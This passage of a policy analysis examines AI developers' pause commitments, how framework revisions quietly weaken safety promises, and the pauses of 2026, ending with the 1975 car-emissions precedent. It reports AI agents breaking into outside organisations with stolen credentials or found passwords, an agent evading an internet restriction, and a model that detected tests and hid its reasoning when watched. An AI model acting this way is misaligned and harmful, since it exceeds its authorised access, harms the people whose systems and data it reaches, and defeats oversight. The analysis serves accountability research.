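The appendix became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. The company had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model as the appendix uses the term. The promise that applies if Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop", and its expectations about future models might meet that condition. Even then, Anthropic would have to delay only if there were clear evidence that no rival was close.

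Amodei's November essay makes a broader statement, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers cannot build AI safely. He believes they can, which is part of the reason he considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The statement has no exception for competitors, but it also has no threshold, test or date, and it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise the danger and then stop.

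### Halt provisions at other developers

Other developers differ in what they would halt and how firmly they promise to do so. The table gives the framework wording that five of them adopted in 2025.

| Developer | What it would halt | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April) | Release of a High model; further development of a Critical one | Until safeguards are in place for High, or OpenAI has specified them for Critical |
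| Google DeepMind (February) | Deployment or further development, as a possible response | If the available safeguards may not be sufficient |
| Meta (February) | Release of a high-risk model; development of a critical-risk one | Until it has reduced the risk |
| Amazon (February) | Deployment | Until appropriate safeguards are in place |
| xAI (August) | A running system, as a possible response | If leaving it on would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe |

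OpenAI and Meta made the firmest promises about development. Amazon's main promise was about deployment, so it gave less protection against theft of a model or its misuse inside the company. Google DeepMind and xAI described a halt only as a possibility. xAI did set a condition for deployment, that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders could check that figure, but a model could lie often and still meet it.

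These differences help to explain two findings that seem to conflict. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks at between 8 and 35 per cent against 65 criteria, and found that nearly all of them failed to specify capability thresholds for pausing development. METR recorded whether a framework had any such condition, which could be just a sentence permitting a halt, whereas Stelling and colleagues looked for one precise enough to apply.

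Several developers also reserved the right to change their commitments in response to rivals. OpenAI's clause of April 2025, the most carefully drafted, lets it reduce its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's clause in version 2.0 could take effect when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold, and it set no minimum for the remaining safeguards. OpenAI's minimum may be very low, however, because its safeguards need only be stronger than those of a rival that could have none.

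Google said that its protocols might depend on those of other developers, but its statement was looser because it did not promise to announce a departure from Google's protocols. All three clauses predate version 3.0 by at least ten months. Making safety promises depend on competitors was already common practice before Anthropic's retreat, although the fear that other companies would copy that retreat is reasonable.

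Meta and Amazon achieved something similar through their definitions. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, and Amazon's on how much more a model helped with weapons than other publicly available research and tools did. If a competitor releases a dangerous model first, a second model of equal ability may add little and fall below the threshold. The commitment then doesn't apply to the second model, so its developer has no exception to invoke or announce. Anthropic's use of 2023 models as a baseline for new kinds of weapons avoids this problem.

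## How commitments disappear between versions

The revision in which Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment also changed dozens of other commitments, most of which the company's announcement did not mention. In September 2026 Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often this happens across the industry.

### What the study counts

Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and each developer's own account of each revision. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu compared twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment. The comparison produced 710 rows, each recording what happened to one commitment in one revision, so a commitment that lasted through several revisions appears more than once.

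Between versions, a commitment can be retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means that the commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened. These labels describe changes to the text, not whether the developer kept the commitment.

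Zhu then classified each material change by what someone reading only the developer's account would learn. A change is "announced" if the reader would know which commitment changed and in what direction. It is "partially announced" if the account names the commitment, or a specific group that includes it, but doesn't make the direction or substance clear. Otherwise it is "silent". Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader learns that the interval changed but not that it doubled.

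Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the developer partially announced, and *S* the number on which it was silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The difference between them, *P*/*M*, is the share of changes that the developer announced only vaguely.

### Anthropic's version 3.0 by hand

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy into version 3.0. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened four, and left nine without a material change. It also added 26 new commitments, for a total of 86 material changes.

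Anthropic announced 28 of the 86, partially announced 31 and did not announce the other 27. The strict rate counts partial announcements as unannounced, which gives 58 of 86, or 67 per cent. The lenient rate counts only the 27, or 31 per cent.

One of the silent changes removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards than the baseline. Another moved Anthropic's plans for security audits into a separate compliance document, in looser terms, and the announcement did not connect the two. One of the partially announced changes removed the rule requiring a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The announcement gave the new timetable for Risk Reports but did not mention that this rule had been removed.

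Some of Zhu's coding is generous to Anthropic. Zhu treats Anthropic as having announced the removal of its old promise to delete a model's weights, because the company said it was replacing its unilateral commitments with more realistic ones. The company did not mention deletion.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al.) cites version 3.0 as evidence that developers can revise their frameworks more transparently, because Anthropic published extensive reasons for its changes. The roughly 14,000-word account explained the main change thoroughly, but a reader could not use it to find most of the other changes.

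### Results for eight revisions

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
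| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

On the strict reading, 252 of the 392 material changes (64 per cent) were silent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 59 to 69 per cent. On the lenient reading, 118 were silent (30 per cent, with an interval of 26 to 35). Anthropic's two revisions account for 42 per cent of the changes, but they do not determine the overall strict rate, because the unweighted average of the eight strict rates is 66 per cent.

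The rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a developer splits one promise into three sentences and mentions the change once in general terms, Zhu may count three partially announced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

The table leaves out xAI because the rates measure what developers' accounts of their revisions omit, and xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The headline figures therefore exclude the least forthcoming developer. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent. One of those changes, in June 2026, replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty in the MASK test with a general statement about acceptable risk,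 which a reader could discover only by comparing the two files.

### Changelogs and redlines

Changelogs that itemised the changes did slightly better than narrative accounts in prose, with a lower strict rate of 61 per cent against 70. Zhu calculated the gap for all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as narratives. About 13 per cent produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could easily be chance.

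The strict rate was more strongly correlated with the number of separate items in an account (rank correlation −0.58) than with the account's length in words (−0.24), though eight revisions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Microsoft had the highest rate and listed six items for 21 material changes.

A redline marks every edit, so Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent-change rate of zero by definition. To check this, Zhu traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline marked all five material changes. Without the redline, two of the five would have counted as silent on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading, even though Anthropic had also published a changelog and a version history.

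Readers still have to interpret a redline. This one marked 15 passages, six of them editorial, and for two of the five material changes Anthropic did not say anywhere whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. But a redline does show readers where the text changed, as it did with the insider exclusion in May 2025. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, according to Zhu's list of versions (the study's main text gives seven), but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

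### Which way the text moves

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes other than additions weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That is 75 per cent, with an interval of 70 to 80 per cent. These changes made up the majority in nine of the twelve pairs, and their overall share stays between 67 and 78 per cent when Zhu excludes any one developer.

Developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48 per cent of all material changes. That would overstate how much developers strengthened their frameworks, because the study counts even a statement that a company "may" do something as a commitment. Still, the 75 per cent figure covers changes to existing commitments, and a framework can gain new commitments while its old ones get weaker.

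The figure also bears on whether developers are learning or being opportunistic. If each revision were equally likely to mostly strengthen or mostly weaken commitments, at least nine of twelve would mostly weaken them about 7 per cent of the time. This is only suggestive, because a developer's successive revisions are not independent.

On the strict reading, developers were also silent about a larger share of weakenings (70 per cent, or 130 of 187) than of strengthenings (52 per cent, or 28 of 54). This was true in seven of the eight revisions. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, where the company was silent about 45 per cent of weakenings and 60 per cent of strengthenings.

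Developers do announce some large weakenings. Meta stated in its changelog that it had changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI listed its clause on less careful rivals in its twelve-item changelog of April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that clause the next day, and experts disagreed publicly about the revision. But OpenAI did not list that it had dropped its promise to keep enabling outside research and government access. Only an optional clause on third-party evaluation remains of that promise.

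The study's most prominent example of a silent weakening is open to dispute. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the pause in version 1.0 with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its changelog did not identify the change. But version 2.2 still included a pause in training as a fallback.

### Two explanations for the silence

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term from her work on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. People in a large organisation specialise, so nobody sees all the small departures from the rules that together make a large one. On this explanation, the people who write a framework's changelog describe the changes they meant to make and miss many others that follow from them. That would make changelogs incomplete, but it gives no reason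 why weakened commitments would be harder to see than strengthened ones.

The other explanation is decoupling, which John Meyer, Brian Rowan and Nils Brunsson described. In decoupling, an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure only loosely connected to what it does. Such an organisation tends to advertise the duties it adds and say less about the ones it loosens.

Companies only partially announced 34 per cent of all material changes, and this large share fits structural secrecy. For example, a company reports that it made its safeguards less prescriptive without saying which ones. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling better. Zhu does not infer that anyone intended to hide anything, since changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

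The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it appears from the 70 and 52 per cent figures, because the difference almost vanishes on the lenient reading. Developers failed to mention 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were, however, less likely to make the direction of a change clear when it weakened a commitment.

### How reliable the coding is

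This finding depends on the distinction between announced and partially announced changes, on which coders agreed least. A Claude model first coded the 710 rows using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 rows individually and accepted the rest after a sample of 45 produced one correction. The same model repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined all 249 rows where any of these runs differed from the earlier codes. New instances of the model then recoded those rows without access to the earlier answers.

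Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Their agreement with Zhu, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on its direction. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate in this sample was 58 per cent under Zhu's codes and 52 and 55 per cent under the models'.

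On rechecking, Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced, which lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. The published interval for the lenient rate, 26 to 35 per cent, covers sampling error but not disagreement about how to classify changes. The conclusion that developers fail to clearly identify more than half of their changes is therefore safer than either exact figure.

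Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the rules, held the hypothesis being tested and settled the disagreements. All the other coders were versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study. Zhu released the coding sheet and the texts, so other researchers can repeat the work.

Human reviewers have corroborated some of the individual changes. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found that xAI had replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. DeepMind had replaced three named oversight councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function", in the same revision that removed the figure from its research threshold. But their tables cannot confirm the overall shares, because they concentrate on changes that weakened commitments and Zhu used examples from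 them to calibrate the coding.

The study also does not compare AI developers' changelogs with those outside AI. Changelogs for bank policies or engineering standards may omit just as much, in which case the omissions would be ordinary corporate practice. Readers would still have trouble finding out what had happened to a particular promise, which is why Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change.

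### Edits without a new version

Developers can also replace a file and keep its version label. Most of the nine replacements Zhu found made harmless changes, such as correcting a surname, adding a hyperlink or fixing punctuation. The exception was Meta's framework of February 2025, which Meta had replaced by 28 March with a text that contained two material changes but kept the same version number, 1.1.

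The first change narrowed the scope of the whole framework. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the replacement dropped "match or", which excludes models that only equal the best. The second changed what triggers the promise not to release a model, from contributing to a "catastrophic outcome" to contributing to a "threat scenario". Two people who downloaded version 1.1 a few weeks apart could therefore have copies that state Meta's commitments differently.

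The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework. Readers therefore cannot check the changes the company lists against the earlier texts.

The Midas Project keeps a public log, Watchtower, of edits to AI companies' policies. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. Such a log can show that a particular edit happened, but it can't show how common unannounced edits are without a count of all edits.

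OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that Anthropic deleted several of its 2023 White House commitments from its transparency hub, apparently without notice. They included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). If so, Anthropic had not abandoned the commitments, but nobody reading the page could have known that until he replied.

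## The pauses of 2026

Anthropic withdrew its general pause commitment in February 2026. Between then and the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI still halted or delayed work on safety grounds at least eight times. Nearly all of these pauses appear to have been discretionary, meaning the developer chose to pause at the time and no earlier commitment required it.

The longest known pause began in the same month as the withdrawal. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The pause delayed the model's release, not training. An unauthorised group still got access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

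### OpenAI's halts

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models it intended to deploy. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes its explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

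Reports differ on why OpenAI paused training. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated story, says that OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that the company paused its biggest run because Astra had proved extremely good at hacking. Both may be right, but about different pauses.

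The reason for a pause matters because OpenAI's rule on Critical models requires a halt when a model has certain abilities, whether or not there has been an incident. The rule could not have applied to Astra before 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. If the two-week pause had ended when OpenAI announced it, it began by 4 August, too early for the rule to have caused it. The rule might explain the hold on the largest run. But OpenAI lifted that hold four days before it declared Astra Critical, so OpenAI either applied the rule while still unsure about the model or held the run voluntarily.

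Rodriguez also reports that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause may have made internal development more secure, which was its stated purpose, but OpenAI did not require the testers' question about Astra's safety to be answered before release.

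In September OpenAI stopped much more of its work. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

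OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it set no date. There are only indirect signs of how long the pause lasted. In late October, Help Net Security reported that another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, met OpenAI's Critical threshold, which suggests that OpenAI was testing advanced models again by then. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. Counting from 25 September, that would put the end of the pause around 6 November, but this is based on one commenter's rough estimate.

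News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's chronology, OpenAI's own researchers had voiced safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release Astra publicly in October and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The halt resembles ordinary product testing, in which a company finds a fault and holds the product back. OpenAI may never release this version. Some weeks later, thezvi was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

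### Anthropic's halted tests and training environments

Anthropic's summer pauses also followed break-ins. After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Its share prospectus in October described test failures involving four models, which may include the same incidents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that a testing partner had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet. The models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours.

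One of them was an early version of a model working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and accessed a person's private data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight or coordinating with each other.

The company then suspended some of the cybersecurity evaluations it runs before releasing a model. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks during training. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* put the pause at several weeks.

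Suspending an evaluation reduces the risk from testing, but it also left Anthropic with less information about what its newest models could do in cyberattacks. A long suspension would therefore have added risk of its own unless the company also held back the models it could not test.

Outsiders knew about these halts because Anthropic reported them. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test of its cyber abilities, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Until then, the public had no reason to ask whether Google had paused anything in response.

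### The delay of the next Claude model

Amodei described Anthropic's best-known pause in his essay of 30 November. He wrote that the company had recently decided that, before training its next generation of models, it needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

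The delay has no fixed end. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The passage announcing the delay refers to a higher standard but does not define it. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders will not learn what progress Anthropic considered sufficient.

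The months Amodei named are compatible with a delay of anywhere from six to thirteen weeks. The upper figure assumes that a run planned for 1 November began on 31 January. Anthropic postponed the start of a run and did not interrupt one, although some headlines described the delay as a pause in training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company's current models remained available.

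Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other safety work. They were roughly 2 per cent of its staff, which thezvi puts at about 5,300 at the end of September, but presumably a much larger share of the teams they left. It was also holding back the general release of some newer models until it had better classifiers, the automated filters that detect misuse.

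Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. METR's findings support him. After examining Anthropic's internal data that autumn, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks equals about twelve weeks of progress at the previous year's pace, or between eight and eighteen weeks across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic would probably lose less progress than that, since it can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

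### What investors heard first

Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a similar delay in its prospectus, filed on 26 October. It had put off the start of pretraining for a new model by over a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue.

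Tech Trenches treats the prospectus and the essay as describing the same delay. This is plausible, since by late October Anthropic could already have decided not to start in November. But reports of the prospectus give only theft as the reason, while the essay also gives alignment. If there was one delay, Anthropic first disclosed it as a business risk and later presented it as an example of responsible conduct. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a costly precaution is also a risk to shareholders.

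thezvi took from the same prospectus that, embedded evaluators aside, Anthropic would slow the frontier only if the whole industry did. Yet the company had just delayed a training run by itself. It was apparently willing to lose some weeks alone, while treating any longer slowdown as something for all developers together. Tech Trenches notes that an Anthropic pledge in June had depended on every rival slowing down as well, and that the November delay "drops the rivals and keeps the exit".

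### Fourteen days before a model helps to build the next

In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic may use the model for alignment, security and safety work during that time. Amodei calls the wait experimental and a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

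Unlike the year's other pauses, this one is a scheduled commitment that starts when training ends and lasts a fixed time. How much progress Anthropic loses depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers can use the old one while they wait. If a new model would make capabilities research 20 per cent faster, Anthropic would lose 2.8 days of progress in a 14-day wait (14 × 0.2) and 12 to 18 days in a wait of 60 to 90 days. The loss grows as models contribute more to research, so the rule will become harder to keep at the stage when Amodei thinks it matters most.

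Anthropic has to judge which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could also make it a better researcher. According to Tech Trenches, the essay suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but it does not say that anyone checks the 14 days, records which projects used the new model, or publishes the record. Without a published record, outsiders could not tell a 14-day wait from a four-day one.

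### Could anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the six weeks. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. It accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the change.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The announcement could then be true even if the delay barely slowed Anthropic's work, because its staff and chips would have been busy with those later stages. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

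Other commenters replied in that discussion, but Anthropic did not. Jacob Young thought somebody would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Another, Afterimage, argued that a mostly fake pause would throw away trust for very little gain, and expected Amodei to risk that only in the last months before superintelligence. Dearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers as a separate drawback.

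These replies work well against the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay. If it had, many employees would know that no run had moved, and a public company would have a lot to lose if one of them said so. The replies are weaker against Archimedes' suggestion that Anthropic relabeled a gap in its schedule, because then there would be no lie for an employee to expose. The staff transfers help more, since relabeling a gap would not require moving more than 100 people, but outsiders can't easily check those either.

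Some outsiders may have been able to see the original plan. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which includes the day the company filed its prospectus. But they were there to measure how fast its models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Embedded evaluators could verify a pause in future if they had enough access, although thezvi writes that developers have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. An evaluator would need the training schedule as it stood before the decision, the date pretraining started, and a record of how the chips were used in between.

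### Does a developer need a rule in order to stop?

The year's record somewhat supports the view that developers can be cautious without a rule that makes them stop. OpenAI interrupted training in August and halted far more of its work in September. Anthropic kept Mythos off the market for about four months. It later delayed a training run in a close race, although it had already given up the commitment that might have required the delay.

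The known halts in training lasted weeks, most of them followed an incident, and the company that started each one decided when to end it. Karnofsky had thought that building security against state-backed thieves might require a pause of years. Nothing either company did in 2026 shows whether it would accept a pause of even one year.

The keep-or-break calculation helps explain the pattern. After its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to prevent a repeat, including its customers' trust and the threat of new laws. Its pauses therefore show how it acts when caution also serves its interests. A pause commitment is supposed to cover the cases where caution does not serve the developer's interests, and voluntary pauses are poor evidence of what a developer would do in those cases.

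Anthropic's November delay is a harder test, since no incident forced it. But Dearnaley, who was guessing at the company's reasons, suggested that Anthropic had become less worried about losing ground because OpenAI had slowed down too and Chinese companies faced new obstacles to copying American models by training on their answers. If he guessed right, OpenAI and Anthropic were in something like the assurance game, where each is willing to pause if the other does. That would count against Karnofsky's expectation that a rival would treat a pause mainly as an opportunity.

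Anthropic's share price does not show how the delay affected its business. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so index funds had to buy them whatever Amodei had written.

A written rule would not by itself have made these pauses longer or easier to check. OpenAI had a rule for Critical models throughout August but still decided for itself when the rule applied and when it had done enough to continue. With a rule, though, a developer could state its condition for restarting before it knows how much it will want to restart. Of the measures in the table, only the 14-day wait has an end point that the developer set by rule in advance.

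| What the developer halted or delayed | Reason | Length | Who decides the end | Did a framework require it? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of Mythos | Model too dangerous for the public | February to June | Anthropic | No rule cited | The release date, but not when the model was ready |
| Anthropic: some cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Models reached outside systems during tests | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic | No rule cited | Only the company's statements |
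| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | OpenAI | Probably not | Only the company's statements |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Astra's hacking ability, according to Rodriguez | A few weeks, until 28 August | OpenAI | Possibly, under the Critical rule | Only the company's statements |
| OpenAI: wider pause for its most capable models | An agent evaded internet restrictions, or agents probed government sites | Uncertain; perhaps about six weeks | OpenAI | No rule cited | Only the company's statements |
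| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Open-ended | OpenAI | No rule cited | That the model is not on sale |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment; no incident | At least six weeks, to January or later | Anthropic | No rule cited | The prospectus and essay, but neither the original date nor the start |
| Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Misuse classifiers need improvement | Until they improve | Anthropic | No rule cited | That the models are not generally available |
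| Anthropic: use of new frontier models for capabilities research | Amodei's concern about AI that improves itself | 14 days after training each model | Fixed in advance by Anthropic | A new rule of its own | Nothing, unless evaluators or a published record confirm it |

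## Fixed reform dates that one party postponed

AI developers have published dated safety promises only since 2023, too recently to show what happens when a deadline slips year after year. Governments have longer records, and in the five cases below, a law or an agreement set the date for a reform and one party later postponed it. These cases can show how postponement works, but not how common it is.

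### Car exhaust limits for 1975

On 31 December 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by at least 90 per cent from the levels allowed in 1970, starting with the 1975 model year. Congress did not know whether the industry could meet the limits, and set the date to force it to develop the technology. Congress also had reason to doubt the carmakers' goodwill, because in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls.

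The Act contained an escape clause. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for one year if he found that four conditions held:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- Companies had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The applicant had shown that the technology was not available in time.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated that it was.

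He had to rule on each application within 60 days.

Volvo and four American manufacturers applied for a one-year postponement in the spring of 1972, and the EPA's Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all on 12 May. He had little evidence that they could meet the limits. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met them, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. He relied on predictions from adjusted test data. One of his officials, George Allen, had explained that wrongly refusing looked safer than wrongly granting the year, because the EPA could still relax the limits later if nobody could comply, but it probably could not take back a year that the industry turned out not to need.

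The manufacturers sued. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the decision back to the EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* and found two faults in Allen's reasoning. One was that the threat behind a refusal was not credible. The EPA could in theory stop companies from selling cars that failed the test, but about one American job in seven depended on car production, and the court thought the agency would never use that power. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had said that Congress would act if a shutdown were in sight. The carmakers were in much the same position as the householders on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain.

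The other fault was that relaxing a standard late puts whoever has prepared for it at a disadvantage. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors could not comply in 1974, the government would probably lower the standard to a level General Motors could meet. By then Ford would have equipped its factories to make cars that were cleaner but drove less well, and customers could buy better-driving cars from a rival.

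The court also cited the Academy's finding that a one-year delay would add little pollution, since the 1974 rules had already removed most of it. It argued that a limited "safety valve" lets a regulator be stricter about everything else, and warned that its view of one suspension did not support further suspensions.

Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay on 11 April 1973. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints his ruling, which set temporary limits for 1975 cars.

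| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Temporary national limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Temporary California limit for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Full limit, first due in 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The temporary national limits required about 86 per cent of the reduction that the full limits would have brought, measured against cars with no emission controls. The California limits were strict enough to force manufacturers to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to every passenger car they sold there. California accounted for about a tenth of national sales, so each company would learn to mass-produce converters without risking its whole output. *The auto pollution muddle* (White, 1973) reports that all parties promptly condemned the compromise.

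The full limits then moved three more times. In 1974 Congress delayed them until the 1977 models. An EPA fact sheet, *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, gives the date as 1978, but a *Science* article from March 1975, reprinted in the Congressional Record, shows that the limits were still due in 1977. The EPA delayed them another year, to 1978, that same month.

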